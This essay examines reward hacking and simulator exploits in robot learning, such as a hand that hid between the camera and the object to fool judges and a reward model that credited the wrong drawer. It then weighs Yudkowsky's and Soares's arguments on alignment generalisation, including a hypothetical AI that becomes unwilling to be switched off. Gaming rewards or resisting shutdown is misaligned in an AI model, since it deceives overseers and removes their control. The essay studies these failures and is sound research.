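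As in the hide-and-seek game, penalties leave the simulator's errors in place, so training will still produce a gait that gains more reward from false friction than it loses for slipping. The penalties therefore work best against exploits that offer a modest advantage and movements that engineers already recognise as harmful.

### Fitting and correcting today's simulators

Recent projects have automated more of the measurement. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) fits the simulator of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to recordings from the hardware. An evolutionary algorithm tries different values for simulator settings that are unknown or hard to measure, and moves towards those that produce simulated data closer to the recordings.

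Two runs of the same gait soon fall out of step, so comparing them moment by moment can show a large error even if the simulator is accurate. The Spot project compares the overall distributions of the data instead. One of its two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance by which the simulated values must shift to reproduce the real ones. If the real values are 1, 2 and 3 and the simulated values are 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k that scores the similarity of two data points:

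MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real data points, and y and y′ are simulated ones. The result is zero if real points resemble simulated points as closely as points within each set resemble each other.

Policies trained this way ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of Spot's default controller. This shows what the whole procedure can achieve, but the comparison is a weak test of the fitting, because the default controller may have been designed with priorities other than speed.

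A close fit doesn't guarantee that each setting is right. The acceleration of a freely turning joint is its torque divided by its inertia, so a simulator that doubles both reproduces the same motion. The two errors stop cancelling when the leg pushes against the ground or carries a load. The recordings therefore have to include movements like those the policy will use.

Fitting also can't add an effect that the simulator has no setting for. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by learning a correction to the simulator from recordings of the real robot. The team first trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, to copy athletic movements, such as jumps and kicks, from videos of people.

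1. The policy learns a movement in simulation, and the robot performs it while cameras and sensors record its states and actions.
2. Software places the simulated robot in a recorded real state and applies the recorded action plus a correction.
3. A second policy learns to choose the correction. Its reward is higher the more closely the next simulated state matches the recorded one, with a penalty for large corrections.
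4. The researchers freeze the correction, add it to the simulator and continue training the first policy there.
5. They remove the correction and run the first policy on the robot.

In symbols, the corrected simulator is

next state = f_sim( s, a + Δ(s, a) )

where f_sim is the original simulator, s the state, a the policy's action and Δ the learned correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the correction weakens the leg commands until the simulated robot can no longer make a jump that the real one can't. The policy then has to find another way to jump.

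Gao and colleagues compared correction methods by treating a second simulator as the real world. With Genesis as the second simulator, the average position error in the hardest movements was 175 millimetres without correction, 186 after system identification and 129 with the learned correction to the robot's actions. System identification increased the error, but the version tested chose from a limited set of values for the masses and motor settings. A network that corrected the simulator's predicted states instead gave an error of 190 millimetres. Correcting the actions may work better because the physics engine still computes the movement, so a correction can't move the robot instantly to a new position.

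On the physical robot, correcting all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, and two robots broke during data collection because the rapid movements overheated their motors. The researchers therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to simulate, using 100 recordings. The position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a balancing pose that was not in the recordings. These trials compared the new policies only with the uncorrected ones, so they do not show that the method is better than system identification on a real humanoid.

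Once the recordings exist, the correction requires little human diagnosis. The researchers did not have to work out that the ankles were too strong or too slow, whereas Tan and colleagues had to diagnose the Minitaur's motors themselves. People still had to run the robot, pay for the damage and decide which joints to correct. The researchers also kept hand-written penalties for slipping, high torque and abrupt actions. Early in training, the penalties for landing badly taught the policy not to jump, so the researchers first allowed deviations of up to 1.5 metres from the target movement and then reduced the limit to 0.3 metres.

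### Has heavy randomization gone out of use?

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that too much randomization makes policies overcautious and that randomization "has fallen out of practice" in favour of careful system identification and better estimates of the robot's state. The first claim has good support. In 2018, the Minitaur policies trained with randomization scored more consistently across simulated conditions but lower on average.

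The second claim is harder to accept as a description of the whole field. Morgenstein and colleagues write from experience with Apollo, a large humanoid made by Apptronik, and don't survey other teams. Aljalbout and colleagues, who do survey the field, describe randomization as one of the most popular approaches and credit it with achievements in walking, object handling and drone racing. They also call system identification crucial in several areas. Their general recipe is to reduce the simulator's errors as far as possible, train the policy to cope with the rest, and adjust the simulator after testing the policy on the robot.

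The two accounts conflict less if the claim is only about wide randomization used as a substitute for measurement. Gao and colleagues used basic randomization before learning their correction. The older projects also combined randomization with measurement. OpenAI calibrated its simulated hand before varying it, and Hwangbo and colleagues modelled the motors precisely and varied the body. The claim may well describe teams that build large humanoids, but the evidence doesn't show that roboticists in general have abandoned randomization.

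Morgenstein and colleagues also argue that an accurate simulator can be a bad place to start learning. A policy explores by randomly changing the target positions of the joints, and the motor torque is the position error multiplied by a stiffness. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, its mass grows by c³ and the stiffness it needs to hold itself up grows by c⁴, but its maximum torque grows by only c³. A robot twice as large has 16 times the stiffness but only 8 times the available torque, so the same random change uses twice the share of that torque, and the motors reach their limits before the robot has learned to step.

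The team first trains a policy in a simulator they know is wrong. It has no joint friction, delay or limits on torque and speed, and its joints are less stiff. While the policy learns to walk there, a second network learns to predict the robot's next pose and foot contacts. The team then trains a new policy in a MuJoCo model they have checked against the hardware, rewarding it for following the predicted movements. They run only this second policy on Apollo, without further training.

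The first simulator allows many exploits, since a policy with unlimited torque can move in ways that no real robot could. The second stage removes many of them because the new policy has to copy the movement with realistic motors. An exploit could still remain if it also works in the MuJoCo model. The paper reports that the policy transfers to the robot but gives no scores from the robot, and it doesn't compare the method with training in the MuJoCo model from the start.

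## Robots trained and scored in the real world

A robot that learns on its own hardware has no simulator to exploit. Motor delays, slippery floors and soft cardboard affect its score from the first attempt. But it learns only about the conditions it trains in and the actions it tries. Its reward also still depends on a camera, sensor or person to detect success.

### An evolved circuit that depended on its chip

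Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes a search that tested every candidate circuit on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit, which could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells.

The task was to tell apart square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz by holding the output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. The cells respond in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves repeat, and Thompson provided no clock or external timing parts. Many people thought the task was impossible.

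An evolutionary algorithm bred a population of 50 circuits. The equipment played ten half-second tones to each circuit and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The voltage meter read the two square waves slightly differently, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output received a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson corrected the two readings with constants that differed by less than 1%, which reduced the score for copying to zero.

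After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Thompson fixed cells at constant values to see which ones affected performance. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which chip designers normally try to keep from affecting a circuit's behaviour.

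The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output sometimes dropped to 0 volts during the 10-kilohertz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output sometimes jumped to 5 volts during the 1-kilohertz tone. The circuit could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

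Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different block of cells on the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. He suspected that the original circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, but he did not test this.

The circuit solved its task on real hardware, so it did not exploit a simulator. But it had overfit to one block of one chip in one temperature range, much as a policy can overfit to a single simulator. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which resembles domain randomization. Testing in the real world therefore protects against errors only under the conditions tested.

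### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Thompson could measure success with a voltmeter, but no equally simple instrument can detect whether a cloth is neatly draped or a hand is holding a ball. Researchers often ask people to judge such tasks, or train a network to judge them.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A network learned a reward that explained those choices, and the robot learned to maximise it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. The choices took less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

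Another simulated robot, meant to grasp objects, learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. This trick did not depend on an error in the simulated physics, since a real hand in front of a real camera would look the same. More comparisons would not have helped, because the judges would have kept making the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

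### Fooling a success classifier on a real robot

Judging every attempt by hand takes too much time, so a common alternative is to train a success classifier, a network that estimates the probability p that the task is complete from a camera image. The policy's reward is often log p, which is about −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. Like a learned simulator, the classifier is reliable only on data similar to its training data, so a policy can earn reward by reaching unfamiliar states that the classifier wrongly classifies as successes.

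Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tested two remedies on a real Sawyer robot arm. For each task, a user provided 80 images of successful outcomes.

- **Questions to the user:** At regular intervals, the software picked the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to show a success, and the user labelled it as a success or a failure. The classifier then trained on the new label.
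- **Failures from the robot's own experience:** The software treated images from the robot's attempts as failures and the user's images as successes, and it kept retraining the classifier on both. A state that the robot visited often lost its reward unless it resembled the user's examples.

Researchers more often ask people to label the images that a classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work well. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of success of 0.5 to a blurred image and 0.97 to an image of an arm hiding an empty coaster. The policy will steer towards the second image, so labelling that one as a failure removes the false reward.

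The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Both remedies | Questions only | Robot's experience only | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Training took about an hour and a half for the mug, four hours for the cloth and three for the book, and the user answered 25 to 75 questions per task. The questions produced only a few dozen labels. The other method used all of the robot's experience but also labelled genuine successes as failures, and the user's answers could correct some of those errors.

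False successes may not explain every failure of the ordinary classifier. In simulated versions of similar tasks, training with an accurate reward given only for complete success also failed in most runs, presumably because the robot seldom succeeded by chance. The repaired classifiers may have helped partly by rewarding partial progress.

Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for the cloth task, based only on the gripper's distance from its final position. The reward measured this distance accurately but not whether the cloth was draped, so the arm moved straight to the final position without draping it.

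### A better robot that opened the wrong drawer

Researchers now often use large pre-trained networks to judge success from video and a written instruction. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot. An off-the-shelf vision-language model often counted failed attempts as successes, and the policy trained on its judgments was much weaker than one trained with a hand-defined success criterion. When software used demonstrations to improve the model's written instructions, the policy did about as well as the one trained with the hand-defined criterion.

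Reward models often credit a robot for performing the right action on the wrong object. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a reward model of that name, reports that an earlier model, RoboReward, often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found in *CriticHack* that Robometer makes the same mistake.

One set of policies trained in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward that Robometer calculated from camera images. A control set trained with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. The policies then ran on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each set.

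| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with the repaired Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The fault was again in the reward, so nothing in the physical world stopped the robot from opening the wrong drawer.

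The success rate alone would not have revealed a problem, since it rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Robometer also passed a standard accuracy test in simulation, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, however, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was high because wrong drawers made up only about 17% of the failures, and many of the rest were attempts that achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

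Luo and colleagues explain why successes and wrong drawers increased together. Their training method penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the ideal result is

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency · exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy opens the right drawer in 10% of attempts, the wrong one in 10%, and neither in 80%, and that the reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If β is 0.5, the new frequencies are about 26%, 22% and 52%. The reward model ranks the right drawer highest, yet the wrong drawer becomes more than twice as common because it replaces attempts that scored even lower.

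This rule needs only the scores of the original policy's attempts, so the researchers could apply it before training. In a second simulated task, a robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. The researchers predicted which of three arrangements would increase wrong stacks. Training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

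The repair scores each attempt on new images that show every object the instruction doesn't mention in its starting position. Opening the upper drawer earns nothing, because the drawer hasn't moved in the images given to the reward model. The repair needs no human labels, but it requires the position of every object, which a simulator records automatically. A robot that trained entirely in the real world would have to estimate those positions and generate the altered images some other way. The real-world trials of the repaired version took place after the others, so changes in the robot or the room could have slightly affected the comparison.

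### Why a real arm kept its habit

Even an accurate reward corrects only the behaviour that a robot tries. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, showed this with a Franka arm that had to push a puck, 7.5 centimetres across, from the centre of a surface to its edge. A depth camera tracked the puck, and the reward at each step was

reward = −(distance from gripper to puck)² − (distance from puck to goal)² + 1 if the puck is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal − 1 if it is off the table

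The researchers trained a policy in simulation with randomized table friction and noisy observations. It failed on the real arm, so they continued its training there for about 90 minutes, using its own attempts as data. They repeated this six times. Each time, the policy settled on an inferior way of pushing and never solved the task.

They then used the simulator differently, to train 15 exploration policies:

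1. Each policy earned reward for progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. A second network tried to guess from the robot's state which policy was in control, and a policy earned more when the guess was correct.
2. The researchers ran these policies on the real arm without changing them.
3. A separate learner, using the same algorithm as before, trained on the data they collected.

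This learner solved the task in all six runs. Each method had only six runs, but a split of six to none would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. Training from scratch on the real arm did worse than either method.

The policy from simulation kept making similar failed pushes, and small random changes rarely led to a much better push that training could reinforce. The exploration policies moved the puck more successfully, so the learner had useful examples.

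Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this problem can be severe, with an example that works roughly like this. At each of ten steps, a robot can stop and collect a reward of 0.5 or continue. If it continues all ten times, it has a one-in-four chance of winning a reward of 1 in the simulator and a three-in-four chance in reality. Stopping is better in the simulator, so a policy trained there stops at once. On the real robot, it collects 0.5 each time and never learns that continuing would earn 0.75 on average.

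Adding random actions hardly helps the robot reach the end. If it follows its policy of stopping 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random between stopping and continuing, it has a 5% chance of continuing at each step and reaches the end about once in ten trillion attempts. Even a robot that always chose at random would reach the end only once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra step would double that number. An exploration policy trained to reach varied states would continue to the end every time, because the simulator models the path correctly and only the reward is wrong.

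A related result limits how much an inaccurate simulator can harm a transferred policy:

real score of the best simulated policy ≥ best possible real score − 2H²ε

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, the reward is at most 1 per step, and ε is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any result of an action. For a 45-step episode, the length in the puck experiment, an ε of 0.001 guarantees a score within about 4 points of the best, out of a possible 45. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of about 40 points, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Exploration policies also need a reasonably accurate simulator, but once its error is below a certain threshold, the learner can get as close to the best real score as desired by collecting more real data.

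The puck policy's habit was an ordinary transfer failure, with no sign that the policy had exploited a particular simulator error. But an exploit could persist for the same reason. A policy that has learned to rely on a simulator's incorrect friction may keep failing in similar ways on the real robot without ever trying the movement that would work.

### Learning on real robots in minutes

Recent projects reduce the need for exploration by starting from vision-language-action models, like those in WoVR, that can already do part of the task. *RL Token* (2026) reports that a few hours of practice on real robots improved such a model's success rate and speed. In *IG-RFT* (2026), models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning succeeded more often on real tasks than a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. The paper also warns that learning purely by trial and error on a real robot makes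 exploration inefficient and raises safety concerns.

The strongest results come from Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, who trained a robot on eight tasks, including flipping an egg, striking a pool ball into a pocket and threading string lights before plugging them in. Their procedure keeps a person involved throughout:

1. A person sets up the cameras and writes a rule that detects success.
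2. If the pre-trained model seldom succeeds, a person guides the robot through demonstrations, and the model imitates them until it succeeds in about 40% of attempts.
3. The robot practises. The model proposes several short sequences of movements, and a small network makes limited changes to each. Another network estimates how much reward every original and changed sequence will lead to, and the robot carries out the best one.
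4. A person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot goes wrong. The corrections become training data, and the person intervenes less and less as the policy improves.

The corrections help in much the same way as Wagenmaker's exploration policies, by showing the learner successful movements it might not have found alone.

After training with an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data, the robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Training took 8,000 to 20,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 13 to 33 minutes of movement, so the 19.1-minute average appears to leave out the time spent resetting the scene between attempts. The average also excludes the demonstrations.

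The success rules were more than 95% accurate. In a candy-scooping task, the software checks for pixels of the candy's colour in the raised scoop, then checks that enough candy has left the scoop over the target container. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is easier to inspect than a neural network, but someone has to write a new one for each task, and a learner could still find the cases in which it is wrong.

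Dong and colleagues guarded against this in their final tests by having a person judge each attempt. A policy that exploited the rule would have failed those tests, so the perfect scores are good evidence that none did. The policies also had few opportunities to find a loophole, since they started with a partly successful strategy and practised for less than an hour with human corrections.

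## Does feedback on capability correct itself?

A robot that relies on a simulator's false friction fails on a real floor, but nothing physical stops a robot that opens the wrong drawer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a similar contrast for advanced AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that the world corrects a learner's false beliefs but not its bad goals, so AI systems will stay competent in new situations more reliably than they will keep to their makers' intentions.

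### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In outline, the reasoning is as follows.

1. There is roughly one correct answer to the question of what the world is like and which actions have which effects.
2. A learner with a false belief makes wrong predictions. Training penalises them and adjusts the learner, which is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that "reality hits back".
3. A faulty way of forming beliefs produces wrong predictions on many subjects, so training corrects that too.
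4. Goals have no single correct answer. Many different goals are consistent, and many lead to the same behaviour in the situations that training covers.
5. Training can therefore produce a system that behaves as intended in those situations and pursues something else in new ones, and no failed prediction reveals the difference.

Suppose a system predicts whether a peg will fit its hole and is trained with the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. If the peg always jams and the system gave jamming a 10% chance, its loss is 2.3 per attempt. Once training has raised that estimate to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1. Two systems that make the same predictions get the same loss, even if one has the goal of building machines and the other of wrecking them.

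Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants. It produced abilities general enough to take people to the Moon, but people did not come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception.

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on his claim that a fairly simple structure underlies all competent thinking, which he says is why abilities learned in one place work elsewhere, and that good goals have no such structure. He also doubts the feedback that people can supply. A system can earn a reward that depends on human judgment by fooling the judges, as the simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the ball did on a small scale. Human raters also make systematic errors that a learner will reproduce.

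### Later versions

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares compares competent thinking to a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as counting apples and counting pebbles rely on the same arithmetic. But competence doesn't determine what a system will use it for, and no similar well pulls the system's goals towards the ones its makers prefer.

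Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds and easily teaches it to let people switch it off. The AI's abilities then begin to work far outside its training, which he calls the sharp left turn. The AI still avoids underestimating bad outcomes, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it stops being willing to be switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Soares relies heavily on human evolution as the one real example of intelligence developing. He concedes that most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late.

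*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, presents the version of the argument that applies most directly to robots. The essay starts from the premise that training environments are always partly wrong, with bugs, mislabelled data and strategies that nobody considered. According to the essay, these environments still make a system more capable, because almost any task exercises general skills and even cheating a good checker takes skill.

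The essay also describes how a capable system can repair itself after training. Suppose flawed data has taught an AI that answers involving logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it relies on this habit to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulated bridge behaves badly, so the AI looks for the mistake and stops trusting the habit. The essay calls the laws of physics and logic "an omnipresent supervisor you cannot hack or escape". But suppose other flawed data has taught the AI to be kind and also to make people depend on it. It may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no collapsing bridge will show that those values are wrong.

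This self-repair works only if the system can detect that its actions aren't achieving its goal, and if its flaws are small enough that it can still reason about them. A typical robot policy meets neither condition. It maps sensor readings to motor commands, and unless its training continues on the robot, a fall doesn't change its network.

### Does any training signal hit back?

Critics of the argument point out that the penalty in step 2 comes from the loss function, the number that training minimizes, and that designers can make it depend on whatever they like. If half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, training penalizes an inconsiderate system just as it penalizes one with false beliefs. On this view, reality has no special role during training, and training corrects goals as much as beliefs.

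Defenders reply that the loss function is only a stand-in for what its designers want. A system with an unrelated goal that has worked out that good behaviour serves that goal for now gets the same score as a system with the intended goal. They add that training pushes a system with half of the abilities it needs to acquire the rest, because the gaps cause failures, but does not do the same for a system with half of the intended values. Critics dispute the claim about values because a system that has learned never to lie will lose points on examples where a lie protects someone from a murderer, so finer training examples do push it towards the rest of the value.

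The robotics cases support the critics on training. During training, the simulator is the only source of feedback, and people designed it, just as they design rewards for good behaviour. Wherever its physics is false, it penalises policies for acting on true beliefs about the world. A walker that behaved as if feet grip the ground would have scored less than the one that hooked its legs together and slid. Policies that set a can down correctly lost the episode when PhysX threw the can out of the basket.

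The symmetry that critics see between physical errors and reward errors ends when the robot leaves the simulator. A slide that depends on false friction fails on a real floor, even if nobody has written a rule against sliding. But a robot whose reward led it to open the wrong drawer can still open that drawer in the real world. Physical errors therefore face a test that reward errors do not, though it is not yet clear whether the result reaches the learner.

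### The cases side by side

The table lists twelve errors from the cases, including some that no learner deliberately sought out and one that lay in the reward.

| Case | Error in training | What exposed it | Response | Did the response hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Integration errors added energy | Sims looked at the winners | He changed the integration method | Apparently, though nobody built the creatures |
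| Feldt's brake programs | A huge force overflowed to zero | Scores that were too good too early | Not described | Unclear |
| Cartwheeling cheetah | No air resistance or realistic motor limits, probably also missed contacts | Speeds that overflowed the engine's numbers | None reported | Researchers still use the task |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Agents could push themselves without touching the ground | Researchers watched the games | Hiders learned to lock the boxes | The error remained |
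| Doom player | Some movements made predicted fireballs vanish | Runs in the real game | More random predictions | Largely: the real score rose from under 200 to 1092 |
| Humanoid in a video model | The box jumped into the robot's hand | Runs on the real robot | Seven rounds of new recordings and retraining | Yes, for the two known tricks |
| Navigation robots | Agents slid along walls | 405 runs in a real room | Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off | In their tests, but Habitat's default stayed on |
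| Peg insertion | Parts overlapped their sockets | Engineers knew about it in advance | Less reward for episodes with overlap | 100 of 120 real insertions succeeded, but friction errors remained |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Missing delays, play in the tendons, a wrong joint model | Drops on the real hand | Randomization and recalibration | The 2018 policy's score fell from 18.8 to 4.0 after the hand changed |
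| Minitaur | Wrong motor model, no delay | The robot fell at once | Measurement of motors and delay | Yes: 1.18 metres per second, against 1.34 in simulation |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Simulated ankles moved unlike real ones | Recordings of the real robot | A learned correction | Partly: errors fell by 18% and 30% on two movements |
| Drawer-opening arm | The reward model gave credit for the wrong drawer | Researchers recorded which drawer opened | Scoring on altered images | Wrong drawers fell from 24.2% to 10.8% of attempts |

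Runs in the real environment exposed six of the errors: those of the Doom player, the two humanoids, the navigation robots, the hand and the Minitaur. No failure in reality changed the learner in any of the twelve cases until people had arranged the run and used its results.

The table can't show how often simulator errors go unnoticed, because it lists only errors that somebody noticed. Some had distorted published results before they were noticed, as sliding did for FGPrompt. Collections of anecdotes have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand, but all of them describe something that surprised somebody.

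### Three loops of correction

Statements such as "reality corrects the learner" are ambiguous because three processes correct mistakes in these cases, each receiving a different signal and working at its own speed.

In **the learner's loop**, the algorithm changes the policy after each batch of training attempts to raise its score. This loop very efficiently corrects errors in the learner's model of the simulator, as when PETS learned to predict MuJoCo, but it can't correct errors in the simulator itself.

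The feedback loop is enough on its own if the simulator is exact. Dharna and colleagues reproduce an interview with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, about its successor, AlphaGo Zero. Over 40 days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then abandoned some of them for openings of its own, which human players now study. Its training corrected human beliefs about Go without an engineer's help because the simulator's rules are exactly those of the real game. Yudkowsky also begins his case with a Go program, AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing itself. Go shows how fast a program can learn, but it is an unusually favourable example because a robot has no exact simulator of the world.

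The engineers' feedback loop begins when somebody runs the policy on a real machine. The engineers then have to notice the failure, find its cause, and change the simulator, the reward or the training data. One round can take a day or several months. The cause is often hard to find, as it was when OpenAI's robot hand dropped its cube.

Researchers have automated parts of this loop. Mouret's transferability approach and ASAP both use real trials to steer training without anyone diagnosing the error, so the loop depends less on human insight than it did when Tan and colleagues disassembled the Minitaur.

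The field's feedback loop is the slowest. Researchers inherit simulators, default settings and benchmarks from each other, and a fault disappears only when enough of them stop using it. Their feedback comes mostly from published scores, and a group that turns off sliding reports lower scores than one that leaves it on. Unless reviewers ask which setting was used, researchers benefit from leaving the fault in place. This helps explain why sliding was still the default in Habitat five years after Kadian and colleagues showed how badly it distorted comparisons.

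The three loops can disagree. Kadian and colleagues completed the engineers' loop in 2020, and the field's loop was still running in 2025.

### Robots that fall

On one reading, the exploits are evidence for Yudkowsky. Behaviour that depends on false physics fails when the physics is real, regardless of anyone's opinion. The Minitaur's designers could see that the robot had fallen over without agreeing on what good walking looks like. But the arm trained with Robometer's reward opened the wrong drawer far more often after training, and nothing physical stopped it. The researchers found the problem because they knew which drawer they wanted and recorded each outcome.

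The contrast is real, but not every exploit leads to a fall. The navigation policies trained with sliding did no worse on the robot than the others. Their simulated scores were wrong, but this showed up only in a statistical comparison with reality across hundreds of runs. Policies like these provide weaker feedback than the argument suggests, since nobody has a reason to look for a mistake when a robot works fairly well.

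### Failures that taught the robot nothing

The exploits can also be read the opposite way, as evidence against the argument, because the learners' own experience almost never corrected their behavior. The navigation robot's policy learned nothing from the walls that stopped it. Continuing to train on the real machine doesn't guarantee a correction either, since Wagenmaker's puck-pushing policy kept its habit when trained that way.

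The essay *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, which defends the claim that a sharp left turn is still to come, names a requirement that helps explain these failures. A learner must be able to discard bad ideas permanently, as a person does on realising that an idea makes no sense, or as a healthy science does when it removes refuted ideas from its textbooks. The language models of the essay's time could discard an idea only within a single conversation, or when their developers retrained them. Most robot policies have the same limitation or a worse one. OpenAI's robot hand adjusted its grip to a larger cube within seconds, but its memory was reset at the start of each episode.

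Reed (2026) gives a broader version of this reading in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would learn to score well on tests, which would only make them appear superhuman. He is disputing the many forecasts in which systems that automate AI research quickly become superhuman at everything else. He reports that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the answers that automatic graders accepted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. He also argues that simulation can't solve this problem, because a system can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand, and some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a choice.

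This is simulation optimization bias on the scale of an industry, although Reed describes his own claims as bombastic and partly guesswork. The evidence from robotics only partly supports him. The cheetah's record scores were progress only on the benchmark, but legged robots do learn in simulation to walk on real ground, often with no further training. This works because engineers have measured the motors and delays that matter, so a small amount of real-world data supports a very large amount of simulated practice.

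Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument have a good answer to the claim that people did all the correcting, which is to count the engineers as part of the feedback. A team that builds a walking robot will keep repairing the simulator until the robot walks, because anyone can see whether it does. If the team were repairing a system's goals, it would have to notice when they were bad, and people often can't tell, even in hindsight, whether advice was honest or a decision was good. The claim that engineers' feedback works for abilities but not for goals is easier to defend than the claim that reality corrects the learner, but it makes the argument depend on what people can notice.

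The cases give mixed support to the Goodfire essay's other claim, that a faulty environment still teaches something. Starting with sliding helped one navigation agent, even when it later had to navigate without it. Wagenmaker's exploration policies came from the same imperfect simulator as the stuck policy and gave another learner the examples it needed. But the Doom controllers that trained with the most predictable monsters learned nothing useful for the real game.

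### Cheap, quick and readable tests

Judging by the cases, the asymmetry seems to exist but depends on the available tests. Physical errors are easy to correct when a real trial costs little, ends soon and has an obvious result, but they can persist for years if any of these conditions isn't met.

Testing in Doom was easy because the real game was another program. The navigation study needed a person to watch every real run, and the ASAP team broke two robots while collecting recordings. Nobody would test Feldt's brake programs on a real aircraft, because a faulty one could tear it apart.

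The number of trials needed depends even more on how obvious the failure is. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in simulation. If it never succeeds on the robot, three trials are enough to show that something is wrong, since a policy with a true 90% success rate would fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. If it succeeds 80% of the time on the robot, an engineer needs about 85 trials for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At six minutes per run, as in the navigation study, that takes eight and a half hours of supervised testing for one policy. Because testing takes this long, an exploit that adds ten percentage points to the simulated success rate will often go undetected.

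The same conditions apply to errors in the reward. Luo and colleagues could repair the drawer reward because anyone can see which drawer is open. It is harder to judge whether a robot has draped a cloth neatly, and harder still to judge whether an adviser has made its user too dependent. Feedback can therefore correct some errors in goals and miss some errors in ability. A subtle friction error in a precision task, for example, may be harder to detect than a robot plainly handling the wrong object. On average, though, the results of physical tasks are probably easier to judge than intentions, which a system can fake.

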